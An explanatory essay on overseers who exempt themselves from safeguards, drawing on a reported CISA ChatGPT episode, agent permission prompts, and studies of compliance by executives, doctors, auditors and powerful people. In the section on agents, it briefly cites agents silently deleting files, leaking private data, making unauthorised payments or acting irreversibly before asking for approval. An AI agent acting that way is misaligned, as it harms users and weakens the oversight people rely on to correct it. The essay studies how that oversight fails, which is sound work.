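# Why overseers exempt themselves, and what that means for human oversight of AI

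## Overseers who also use what they oversee

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people or organizations, called overseers, the authority to check, stop or correct an AI system, or to set the rules for its use. A government department that decides which chatbots its staff may use is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reads what an AI tool proposes to do before approving it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell AI products routinely tell their customers to check the output.

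Many overseers also rely on the system they oversee to do their own work. Safeguards create friction for the people subject to them by taking time and effort and interrupting their work. Overseers in this dual role feel that friction themselves and often have the power to reduce it. An episode at a US government agency in 2025 shows this clearly, though some of the facts are disputed.

### The CISA exception

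The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends civilian federal networks. It is also an overseer, because federal agencies have to comply with DHS security directives, according to CISA, and CISA monitors whether they follow the one on cloud services.

Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in May 2025, while its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was tightening its rules on chatbots. Until then, employees could use commercial products such as ChatGPT only with publicly available information, as Boyce (2024) explained in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, which announced an internal alternative called DHSChat. A new policy then ended that permission for many staff. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray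 (2025) told members of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. Murray added that DHSChat could take documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive but unclassified government information.

Politico broke the story in January 2026, relying on unnamed department officials. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) retells it in the most detail. Shortly after arriving, Gottumukkala personally asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most employees. The request went to CISA's own Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, so an office inside the agency was deciding on a request from the agency's head. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala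 had "forced CISA's hand". He then reportedly uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. Security sensors raised several automated warnings in the first week of August alone, and senior officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage. Their conclusions are not public.

CISA's spokeswoman, however, told Hansen, who covers government technology for the trade publication MeriTalk, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". By the agency's account, he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) included the same defence. The mid-July date is hard to reconcile with warnings in August, unless the warnings came weeks after the uploads.

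Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for the records that would settle most of this: the basis for the approval, the scope of the approved and actual use, and the files. Later that month the department moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) quotes a senior department official praising Gottumukkala's work, so the move is not evidence of a finding against Gottumukkala.

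### What counts as self-exemption

CISA's defence amounts to saying that Gottumukkala had an exception, meaning permission, granted through a recognised procedure, not to follow a rule. A workaround is an unapproved way of getting work done without following the rule, such as when an employee emails a file home to paste it into a chatbot.

Self-exemption, in either form, is an overseer's use of their authority or position to escape a safeguard that still applies to others in the same situation. It therefore matters whether the overseer got the exemption because of their position, and whether comparable people remained bound by the safeguard. The public record doesn't establish either point in the CISA case. The unnamed official's remark suggests pressure from above, but if "some employees" with similar needs got the same exception on the same terms, the acting director got no special treatment.

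Permission to access ChatGPT does not necessarily include permission to upload restricted documents to it. If the exception covered only access, the uploads were a workaround under cover of that exception, and the approval does not justify them.

A few harder cases show where the edges of the definition lie.

Formal approval is not enough to show that an exception was justified when the approver works for the applicant. A better test is whether the office would have approved the request from a junior employee with the same need. TechRepublic reports that Gottumukkala later tried to remove CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and that other political appointees blocked the attempt. No report connects this with the ChatGPT request, but it illustrates why a chief information officer might find such a request hard to refuse, whatever its merits.

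Suppose a hospital's head of IT suspends a rule requiring two people to approve system changes, because an attack has taken down patient records and the second approver is on a plane. This is not self-exemption if anyone in the post could do the same in the same emergency, and if the rule resumes when the emergency ends. It becomes self-exemption if the head of IT keeps the override on for months because work is easier without the rule.

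When everyone ignores a rule, an overseer who ignores it too gains no special freedom. Bloomberg Law notes that corporate and government officials keep using public chatbots despite well-known risks, and some overseers who break chatbot rules are probably just doing what their colleagues do. It would be different if the overseer punished others for breaking the same rule.

An overseer can keep following a rule but stop paying attention. Such an overseer claims no freedom that others lack and still carries out the check, but it no longer catches much. A possible example comes from Kingsland, Georgia, where the city manager, Lee Spell, drafted ordinances with ChatGPT. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Transformer, whose reporter analysed 1,974 of Spell's sessions. Spell said that every ordinance gets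 human review. Yet some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda, and an anti-discrimination policy written from one prompt passed four days later with only the contact details changed. The city had no documented AI policy, so Spell was not exempting himself from an AI rule. The short sessions also don't prove that the review was thin, since Spell or a colleague could have read the drafts carefully outside ChatGPT.

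Self-exemption and inattention can leave the same error uncaught, but they are different failures. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a way to tell them apart. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it;
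- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it;
- self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep their mind on the job;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests suitable weight.

An overseer who bypasses a safeguard for convenience has a problem of intentions. One who stops paying attention during the four-hundredth routine check lacks self-control, and soon lacks epistemic access too. However, Sterz and colleagues allow that "learned carelessness", in which a long run without trouble teaches people to check less, could count as a failure of either self-control or intentions.

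They also explain how a dual role can compromise an overseer's intentions even when the overseer acts in good faith. Their example is a personnel manager who uses an AI system to pick job candidates and must also guard against unfairness in its picks. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview extra candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager's two duties conflict.

### Agents and permission prompts

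The dual role has spread with AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. If someone asks how to clear out old files, a chatbot gives instructions, but an agent may search the folders, write a deletion command and run it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list silent deletion of files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments among the risks. They argue that testing before release cannot cover all of these, because agents are meant to work without anyone specifying their steps in advance.

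The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can correct, a system's action before it takes effect. With agents, this often takes the form of a permission prompt, where the agent stops, displays the command it is about to run, and waits for a yes or a no. The person answering is typically the user who set the task and is waiting for the result. Mitchell and colleagues focus on this dual role, in which the user has to pursue a goal with the agent while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate.

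An agent's request for approval does not always give the user real control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several points at which a human can be involved, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, and the human sees different things at each. A user who approves a broad plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. If the agent has done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

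### The argument in five steps

The worry about overseers who use what they oversee can be put as an argument:

1. Many overseers of AI have a dual role.
2. People in that position loosen safeguards for themselves.
3. Where they keep the safeguard, their attention declines.
4. Human-in-the-loop designs rely on these people.
5. So human approval is weak protection where the overseer wants speed.

The second and third steps each support the conclusion independently. Even if someone showed that overseers never exempt themselves, the problem of tired users clicking yes would remain.

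The easiest step to accept is that many overseers also use what they oversee. Mitchell and colleagues say that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and they base this largely on how vendors build their products and what they tell customers. A count of who approves agents' actions at work could overturn this claim if it showed that most approvals come from dedicated reviewers who have no use for the result.

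Testing the claim about loosening safeguards requires comparing overseers with other employees, which the CISA case doesn't allow. It made the news because of Gottumukkala's job; a junior analyst who did the same would probably have stayed anonymous. Surveys of executives come closer, provided they also cover staff who encounter the same rule equally often. The claim would be wrong if overseers and other employees broke or escaped the same rule at the same rate, given equal friction and opportunity. Overseers might even do so less often, because they tend to know why a rule exists and may have more to lose from a scandal.

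Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Their position paper draws on research into older kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts, so it makes this decline in attention plausible but does not measure it. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference does seem to make the user's task harder, but it does not show that practice will not help.

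An employer can test whether reviewers' attention declines by measuring their catch rate, the share of dangerous or wrong actions they stop. A high approval rate would not prove a decline, because a careful reviewer of a mostly reliable agent would also approve nearly every request. The employer can estimate the catch rate by planting known, harmless errors among the real work. If the rate held steady over months of routine approvals, the claim that attention declines would be wrong.

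Reliance on these people varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, alongside monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. If these other measures stopped nearly all serious errors, and removing the human approver made no difference to the harm done, weak human approval would matter little. But the document would also let developers and deployers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Someone has to judge when it has, and a deployer who wants the work done faster would make that judgement as both overseer and user.

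The conclusion could be wrong even if the premises are true, because an inattentive reviewer may still catch enough errors to be useful. The most direct test would give the same planted errors to two groups of approvers, one that needs the agent's work to meet a deadline and one with no stake in it. If both groups caught most of the errors, the conclusion would be refuted. If both caught equally few, something other than the wish for speed would be weakening approval, and giving the job to a disinterested reviewer would not fix it.

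## Whether people in charge break rules more often than others

Hardly any research compares overseers with other people who face the same rule under the same conditions. The nearest evidence comes from corporate security, medicine and auditing, and much of it concerns people who simply have more authority or expertise than those around them. In most of these comparisons, the people with more authority or expertise comply slightly less than the others, though in some they comply as well or better.

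### Executives and security leaders

Ivanti, which sells IT management and security software, surveyed 454 executives, 902 security professionals and 5,202 office workers in nine countries in late 2022. Its *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023) reports that 49% of top executives had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. Gottumukkala reportedly made such a request at CISA. But Ivanti gives no matching figure for office workers, so the 49% doesn't show that executives ask more often than other employees.

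Executives may also have more reason to ask, because someone who travels every week will run into a block on foreign logins that doesn't affect a clerk at head office. Those who asked could include people with a real need as well as people who disliked an extra step.

Ivanti did ask both groups some questions. Among executives, 24% had never changed the password they were given for work applications when they joined, compared with 14% of frontline office workers. Executives were also more likely to admit opening files they did not need for their role, at 34% compared with about 12% of office workers (648 people).

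These gaps are large, but Ivanti's figures are sometimes inconsistent. It reports the share of executives who let friends or family use a work device at least monthly as 45% in one place and 27% in another. It also variously describes executives as three, four and five times as likely as office workers to share a password with an outsider. All of the answers are self-reported, and an executive with a secure position may find it easier to admit a lapse than an office worker who fears for their job.

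Some of Ivanti's most striking results have little to do with self-exemption. Among people who knew that phishers had targeted them, 35% of executives clicked a link or sent money, compared with 8% of office workers. People who fall for a trick aren't deciding that a rule doesn't apply to them, and Ivanti suggests that attackers put more effort into the messages they write for executives. Executives were also 2.5 times as likely as the average employee to contact their security team, which counts in their favour.

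UpGuard (2025), which sells software for managing cyber risk, reported that 90% of the security leaders it surveyed used unapproved AI tools at work, compared with about 80% of employees. Security leaders are overseers in the full sense, since their job includes enforcing the rules on which tools staff may use.

However, the two percentages come from separate surveys. The polling company Dynata surveyed 542 security leaders at firms with more than 200 staff in the United States, Canada, India and four other Asia-Pacific countries. The employee figure comes from 1,020 people in the United States and Britain who answered through Prolific, an online survey platform. Differences between the panels or their firms could easily explain the ten-point gap. Security leaders may also open unapproved tools to find out what their staff are using.

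The mix of countries is a less likely explanation for the gap. Wright (2025) reported in *Shadow AI* that people in the Asia-Pacific region used unapproved tools less than others did. Only the survey of security leaders covered that region, so respondents there probably lowered the leaders' average and made the gap look smaller.

The gap is wider for habitual use. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, UpGuard found that 68% of security leaders used unapproved tools in their daily work, while about half of all workers used them regularly.

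UpGuard also broke its results down by rank. Mid-level managers and junior employees were the most likely to use unapproved tools at all, while executives were the most likely to use them regularly. Wright puts senior leaders' regular use 50% above other employees'. Regular use probably creates more risk of a data leak than occasional use.

It isn't clear how many of these people knew they were breaking a rule. Fewer than half of workers said they knew and understood their company's AI policy, and companies don't always ban the tools they haven't approved.

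### Doctors as patients

Medical records don't rely on self-report, and they allow a comparison that fits the question unusually well, because doctors apply medication guidelines to other people and are sometimes patients under the same guidelines.

In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used administrative records on the whole population of Sweden to study 63 such guidelines. One recommends that people keep taking statins, which lower cholesterol, after a heart attack. Others advise older people against certain sleeping pills, or pregnant women against certain antidepressants. For each guideline, the researchers identified the patients it covered and checked their pharmacy purchases to see whether they had followed it. A heart attack patient, for example, counted as following the guideline if they bought statins between 12 and 18 months after leaving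 hospital.

The sample contained almost 5.9 million people. About 149,000 of them had what the researchers call access to expertise, meaning they were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, income, education and place of residence, among other things.

Finkelstein and colleagues found that people without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Similar people who were doctors or had one in the close family followed them 50.6% of the time, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. Most of the gap seems to come from the doctors themselves. It grew to 8.4 points when the researchers counted only doctors as having access to expertise, and shrank to 1.8 when they removed doctors from the sample.

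The results for individual guidelines varied considerably around the average. Access to expertise was associated with lower adherence for 41 of the 63 guidelines, but only 20 of those differences were statistically significant. For the other 22, it was associated with higher adherence, and three of those differences were statistically significant.

Doctors may depart from guidelines because they know which ones rest on weak evidence. If so, the gap in adherence between people with access to expertise and everyone else should be larger for weaker recommendations. Among pregnant women it was. Those with access to expertise followed the advice 2.3 points less often than others for drugs that doctors should prescribe in pregnancy only when clearly needed, and 1.2 points less often for drugs that pregnant women should not take at all. But for guidelines on older people and specific illnesses,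 the gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was stronger, a difference that could be chance. Better judgement about evidence therefore explains only part of the pattern.

Doctors and their families trailed everyone else by the most, 5.2 points, in following the guidelines on antibiotics. These guidelines tell doctors to start with a drug that acts on a narrow range of bacteria, and their main purpose is to protect public health. A patient who would prefer a broader drug is asked to accept a narrower one mostly for other people's benefit. This makes the antibiotic guidelines more like a workplace safeguard than any others in the study.

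Easier access to drugs does not explain the results either. People with access to expertise took more prescription medicines, but they fell short by similar amounts on guidelines to take a drug (2.9 points) and to avoid one (3.4 points).

The study still does not show self-exemption. The Swedish authorities track adherence to their treatment guidelines but do not require it, so a doctor who departs from one is not escaping a rule that binds other patients. The records do not show who wrote each prescription, so the doctors may have treated themselves, persuaded a colleague or left a prescription unfilled. Departing from a guideline can also be good care. Finkelstein and colleagues cite evidence that patients do worse when their doctors stray from prescribing guidelines, but they do not determine whether doing so helped or harmed the doctors in their own data.

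A 2021 study that they discuss points slightly the other way. Frakes, Gruber and Jena compared the care that military doctors and other US military personnel received as patients, looking at treatments that health policy experts rate as high or low in value. The doctors were slightly more likely to get the high-value treatments and avoid the low-value ones.

### Hand hygiene on hospital wards

Hospitals require everyone who touches patients to clean their hands at set moments, such as before a procedure. Each cleaning takes a few seconds, many times a day, and mainly protects someone else. Because observers can watch whether people comply, hand hygiene is one of the most heavily studied workplace rules.

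The systematic review *Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses* (2022) pooled 105 studies from hospitals in high-income countries. Nurses cleaned their hands on 52% of the occasions that called for it and doctors on 45%. Most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, but the difference was also 7 percentage points in those with a low risk. It was the same size whether or not staff knew they were being watched, so it does not appear to depend on doctors feeling unobserved.

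The studies' results varied so much that the pooled averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Nurses also handle patients more often, which may build a stronger habit of cleaning their hands, while doctors on ward rounds move quickly from bed to bed. A doctor usually has higher status than a nurse but does not necessarily enforce the hand-hygiene rule. The 7-point difference therefore mixes the effects of status, training and workload.

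*Significant heterogeneity in hand hygiene compliance between different physician groups* (Yow, Callery and Vearncombe, 2011) reports on 1,292 occasions when doctors or medical students at a large Toronto hospital should have cleaned their hands. Senior staff physicians did so 71% of the time and the residents and fellows training under them 61% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Medical students did so 67% of the time. The people in charge broke the rule least often of the three groups, although doctors as a group did worse than the hospital's overall rate of 79%. When auditors were unsure of a doctor's rank, they asked the doctor to confirm it, so some doctors probably knew about the audit, and senior staff may have had more reason to set an example.

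*Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* found the reverse. Residents and faculty, counted as one group, complied 30.9% of the time, compared with 45.9% for interns and 57.9% for nurses. The interns' and nurses' totals are hard to trust, because each is higher than that group's rate at any of the five moments that make up the total. The gaps between groups were smaller at the individual moments, and at three of the five the researchers found no significant difference. Because the study combines residents with faculty, it also can't be used to make the comparison that mattered in Toronto.

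In several studies from African hospitals, doctors followed hand hygiene rules more often than nurses. *Implementation of the WHO hand hygiene strategy in Faranah regional hospital, Guinea* reports that doctors complied 51.7% of the time and nurses 5.3% before an improvement programme. Both groups improved greatly afterwards, and doctors stayed well ahead. *An Intra-COVID-19 Assessment of Hand Hygiene Facility, Policy and Staff Compliance* covered one hospital in Sierra Leone's capital and one outside it. Overall compliance was only 18.6%, and nurses' odds of complying were 37% lower than doctors' after adjustment for other factors.

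Yet *Hand Hygiene Compliance at Two Tertiary Hospitals in Freetown, Sierra Leone*, which covered over 10,000 occasions for hand cleaning in 2021, reports that nurses complied 52% of the time and doctors 44%. The gap is almost exactly the same as in the review of richer countries.

The order can even change within one hospital. *Utilizing the SEIPS model to guide hand hygiene interventions* reports that doctors at a hospital in Ethiopia initially cleaned their hands 12.4% of the time, nurses 8.7% and midwives 6.4%. After an improvement programme, midwives reached 75.0%, nurses 74.4% and doctors 65.0%. One possible explanation is that doctors lead where supplies and training are scarce, because they get both first, but fall behind once everyone can comply and compliance depends on whether people bother. The Guinean hospital, where doctors remained ahead, does not fit that explanation.

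### Managers who override controls

The kind of self-exemption that worries auditors most is management override, in which managers set aside controls they are responsible for. A manager might, for instance, tell a bookkeeper to record a sale that has not taken place. The same controls may work well against everyone else.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board considers fraud by management harder for an auditor to detect than fraud by employees, because managers can often "override controls designed to prevent similar frauds by other employees". Its latest standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, therefore tells auditors to keep the possibility of override in mind throughout an audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board takes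 the same view, and its *AS 2401* describes management as having a "unique ability to perpetrate fraud".

Both standards concern what managers can do, not how often they do it. The best-known figures on frequency come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members supplied details of 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. They named an override of existing controls as the main weakness behind 19% of the frauds. The most common weakness was a lack of controls, at 33%.

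Override was the main weakness in 19% or 20% of cases, whether the culprit was an ordinary employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. ACFE evidently counts junior staff who get round a control as well as managers who set one aside, so its figure covers more than what auditors call management override.

Rank made a much bigger difference to the size of the loss. The median loss was $50,000 when an employee committed the fraud, $125,000 for a manager and $475,000 for an owner or executive. Frauds by owners and executives also went on for a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by employees.

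ACFE's figures cannot show which rank commits fraud most often. Owners and executives accounted for 16% of the cases, which is probably more than their share of the workforce in most large organisations, but ACFE does not report rates per person. The sample also includes only frauds that were discovered. Executives' schemes take longer to discover, so many may never enter the data. But organisations may be more willing to pay for an investigation when the loss is large, which would push the executives' share up.

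Auditors have broken rules meant to keep them honest. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm EY $100 million. EY admitted that its audit staff had cheated for several years on the ethics exams for their accounting licences and on other required courses, and that the firm had withheld evidence of the cheating from the regulator. In April 2024 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of its staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests. Partners took part, as did the head of the firm's audit practice, whom the board fined and barred.

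These cases show that people who check others for a living will cheat when they are tested themselves, even on ethics. They don't show that auditors cheat more than lawyers or engineers who sit similar tests, because the regulators had no reason to make that comparison. Cheating was also widespread among colleagues at both firms, so the partners who cheated weren't exempting themselves from a rule that everyone else followed.

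### How large and how general the difference is

Where researchers have measured compliance directly, the gap is usually modest. In Sweden, doctors and their relatives failed to follow a guideline 49.4% of the time, compared with 45.6% for people with no doctor in the close family, a relative difference of about 8%. In the pooled hand-hygiene studies, doctors missed about 15% more occasions to clean their hands than nurses did. For doctors as patients, the gap is closer to 20%. The vendors' surveys show larger gaps, particularly in Ivanti's questions about passwords and files, but they are the weakest evidence.

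By these measures, most rule-breaking has little to do with being in charge. If doctors in the hand-hygiene studies had cleaned their hands as often as nurses did, staff would still have missed nearly half of the occasions when they should have. An organisation that dealt only with its executives' lapses would probably leave most of its problem in place. ACFE's loss figures are still a good reason to pay those lapses special attention, since one senior person with wide access can do more harm than several juniors who break the same rule.

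In many settings, people in charge seem to follow rules slightly less often than others, but local conditions often cancel the difference. It disappears or reverses among senior doctors in Toronto, among US military doctors, in several African hospitals, and for occasional use of unapproved AI tools.

The second step of the argument, that people in a dual role loosen safeguards for themselves, therefore holds only in a limited form. Overseers and experts often break rules that they apply to others, and neither knowing a rule nor enforcing it reliably makes people follow it. The evidence that they break rules more often than other people is patchy, and almost none of it separates using authority to escape a rule from other ways of breaking it. An employer could test whether authority helps people escape rules by comparing how often requests for an exception to the same rule succeed at each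 rank when the stated need is the same. It may already have the records to do this.

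## Power as an explanation

Some psychologists argue that power itself makes people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves. On this view, a promotion alone would push an ordinary person towards self-exemption, even without bad character or an unusual workload. Researchers can test this idea in experiments by randomly assigning who feels powerful, which they cannot do when they compare doctors with nurses or executives with clerks.

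*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports the most direct test, five experiments on 338 Dutch students. It defines moral hypocrisy as failing to follow the moral rules one professes, so someone who breaks a rule and is happy for everyone else to break it too doesn't count as a hypocrite.

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky had reasons to expect that power would make people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves. Society gives judges, teachers and police officers the right to lay down rules for others, so people who feel powerful may be readier to pass judgement. Power may also loosen their own conduct. According to the approach-inhibition theory of power, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003, powerful people pay more attention to possible rewards and care less about other people's disapproval, which normally keeps self-interest in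 check. Lammers and his colleagues thought that a sense of entitlement linked the two effects, because people who believe they deserve their position feel free both to prescribe rules and to bend them.

### The dice game

In the first experiment, the researchers asked 61 students to recall a time when they had either a lot of power or very little. Some then judged how acceptable it is for people to overstate their travel expenses. The others got a chance to cheat. Each rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a cubicle to produce a number from 0 to 99, then reported the result, which set their number of tickets in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Honest reports should average about 50, so a higher average reveals cheating in a group, but not who cheated.

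Students who had recalled being powerful claimed more tickets than those who had recalled being powerless (p = 0.04). They also judged expense padding more harshly, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05 (p = 0.08). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if power had no effect. The combined pattern of stricter judgement and looser conduct was clearer (p = 0.009). It accounted for about 12% of the variation in responses once the other effects were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.12).

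The students who judged were not the ones who rolled the dice, and padding expenses is a different offence from inflating a dice roll. The experiment therefore did not show anyone breaking a rule they had just endorsed.

### Judging oneself and others

In three further experiments, 172 students rated how acceptable an offence was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). All answered the same question, but half imagined committing the offence themselves and half imagined someone else committing it. The offences were speeding on a quiet road when late for an appointment, leaving spare-time wages off a tax return, and keeping an abandoned stolen bicycle when too poor to buy one.

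The researchers also varied how they induced power. In the speeding experiment, they assigned students to be prime ministers or civil servants in a simulated bureaucracy and told the prime ministers they could direct the civil servants. The tax experiment used the recall task again. In the bicycle experiment, students did a word-search puzzle designed to bring power to mind without their noticing.

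A final experiment, with 105 students, tested the role of entitlement. The students recalled having high or low power, and also either a position they felt entitled to or one they did not. They then answered the bicycle question. These are the average ratings from all four experiments:

| Offence and source of power | Students | High power: self / others | Low power: self / others |
|---|---|---|---|
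| Speeding, assigned roles | 42 | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
| Undeclared wages, recalled experience | 88 | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |
| Stolen bicycle, word puzzle | 42 | 4.43 / 2.93 | 3.16 / 4.70 |
| Stolen bicycle, legitimate position | 105, with the row below | 6.90 / 5.09 | 4.38 / 4.69 |
| Stolen bicycle, illegitimate position | as above | 3.87 / 6.00 | 4.29 / 5.07 |

In the first three rows, students with high power excused themselves more than they excused others, by between 0.94 and 1.50 points. Students with low power did not, and in the tax and word-puzzle experiments they were significantly harder on themselves than on others, which the researchers called "hypercrisy".

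In the pooled data from those three experiments, students with high power were stricter about other people's offences than students with low power (partial eta squared 0.17) and more lenient about their own (0.07). The effect on leniency towards oneself, which matters more for self-exemption, was therefore the weaker of the two.

Students who recalled holding power that they did not deserve rated their own offence 2.13 points less acceptable than someone else's (p = 0.01), while those who recalled legitimate power rated their own 1.81 points more acceptable (p = 0.06). If this reversal is real, entitlement drives the double standard, and control over other people is not enough to produce it.

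But the experiments were small. The last one divided 105 students into eight groups of about 13, and the speeding and word-puzzle experiments had only 10 or 11 students per group. Several of the key comparisons have p-values between 0.02 and 0.08, so a few different answers could have changed which results counted as significant. The word-puzzle experiment's main statistical test is also misreported, since it implies 74 participants instead of 42. The averages and the p-value fit 42, so this is probably a slip that doesn't affect the result.

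The students had also held power for only a few minutes, or had only recalled having it. None of them had a safeguard to enforce or a job to finish, and after the dice game the researchers measured opinions about imaginary offences. An executive's opinion about skipping a security check may not match what the executive does.

### The fraud inquiry

Diederik Stapel, the paper's second author, invented or manipulated data for many of his publications. Tilburg University suspended him in September 2011, and the three Dutch universities where he had worked set up committees to examine everything he had published. Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, found 55 fraudulent papers among 137 publications, and serious evidence of fraud in another ten.

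The Tilburg committee examined *Power Increases Hypocrisy* and did not list it among the publications with established fraud in the inquiry's final report, *Falende wetenschap* ("Flawed Science") (Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012). The paper is also not among Stapel's 58 retracted publications. The committees concluded that none of his co-authors was complicit in the fraud.

There is therefore no finding of fraud against this paper, and Stapel's conduct elsewhere does not amount to one. However, establishing that an effect is real requires new data, which a fraud inquiry does not provide.

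### Replications of related work

This debate includes no published attempt to repeat the 2010 paper's five experiments with larger samples. The closest evidence comes from attempts to repeat related studies and from checks on the wider research into dishonesty.

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky took their method of comparing judgements of oneself and others from Valdesolo and DeSteno, who reported in 2007 that people also excuse members of their own group more readily than outsiders. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, Robertson and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 study online with 610 Americans in minimal groups, which researchers create on a trivial basis. They then ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans.

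The original findings did not replicate. Robertson and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed because they did find some favouritism towards fellow members in the minimal groups, and harshness towards the other side in the political ones. Their results weaken confidence in the line of research that produced the 2010 method. However, the study was about group loyalty and did not vary anyone's power, so it does not settle whether power produces a double standard.

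A well-known earlier paper, which Galinsky also co-wrote, reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same set of studies, found no evidence of this effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. People who struggle to see how a rule looks to others might exempt themselves more easily, so this result weakens the case for one way power could lead to self-exemption. Power could still do so in other ways, such as by making people care less about disapproval.

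The recall task may be part of the problem. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with the 2010 paper, argues that the task's effects depend on how easily people can recall a memory. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power may not feel powerful afterward. This could explain why results vary between samples, but it would also make the task a less dependable way to study power. Three of the five hypocrisy experiments relied on it.

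In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 test results from 99 articles on dishonest behaviour that used at least one of four common methods, including dice games. From the spread of the significant results, he estimated that exact repetitions would succeed about 38% of the time, with a plausible range from 26% to 49%.

He also estimated that about 8% of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, gave a significant result, compared with 69% of the published tests. This gap suggests that many tests without significant results were never published. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one usable result, the results were too uniform to be likely without some selection.

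Bartoš coded all the results alone, though his conclusions held when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from well-run studies. He warns that the estimates do not measure the quality of any particular article, but says that studies with large samples and very low p-values, such as below 0.001, are more likely to replicate. The individual hypocrisy experiments have neither large samples nor p-values that low.

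### What the pooled studies add

*Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It separates the effects of power on unethical behaviour from those of status. Power here means control over things other people need or want, and status means having other people's respect.

This distinction may help explain why the differences between ranks in hospitals and companies are so uneven. A senior doctor has both power and status. If power makes people less careful about following rules, while the wish to keep others' respect makes them more careful, the two effects could partly cancel, and the balance could differ between wards. This is a guess, because none of the hand-hygiene studies measured power and status separately.

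*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples and 269,534 participants, gives clearer support to the idea that power changes behaviour. It tests Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's theory and concludes that the theory is "well-supported". Power was more strongly related to the outcomes that the theory links with pursuing rewards, such as positive feelings and disinhibited behaviour, than to those it links with caution. Power influenced behaviour largely through people's feelings.

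This substantially supports one premise of the hypocrisy claim, that power makes people act with less restraint. But disinhibited behaviour is broader than rule-breaking, and may include a manager speaking up first in a meeting. The theory also doesn't predict that powerful people will be stricter with others, which is half of what Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky set out to show.

The meta-analysis is also better evidence for the direction of power's effects than for how much a promotion changes someone's compliance with a workplace rule. Combining studies reduces the noise from small samples but doesn't by itself correct for unsuccessful studies that nobody published. Power seems likely to weaken restraint somewhat, but it is much less certain that power produces the full double standard.

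Double standards can also arise without power. Junior employees have as much reason as chief executives to want to keep seeing themselves as moral. Judging oneself gently and others strictly may help people do so, as Weiss, Burgmer and Mussweiler (2018) note in their study of distrust's role in moral hypocrisy.

### Moral licensing and leaders' credit

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something less good. A security chief who has spent the morning turning down risky requests might feel entitled to make one small exception for themselves.

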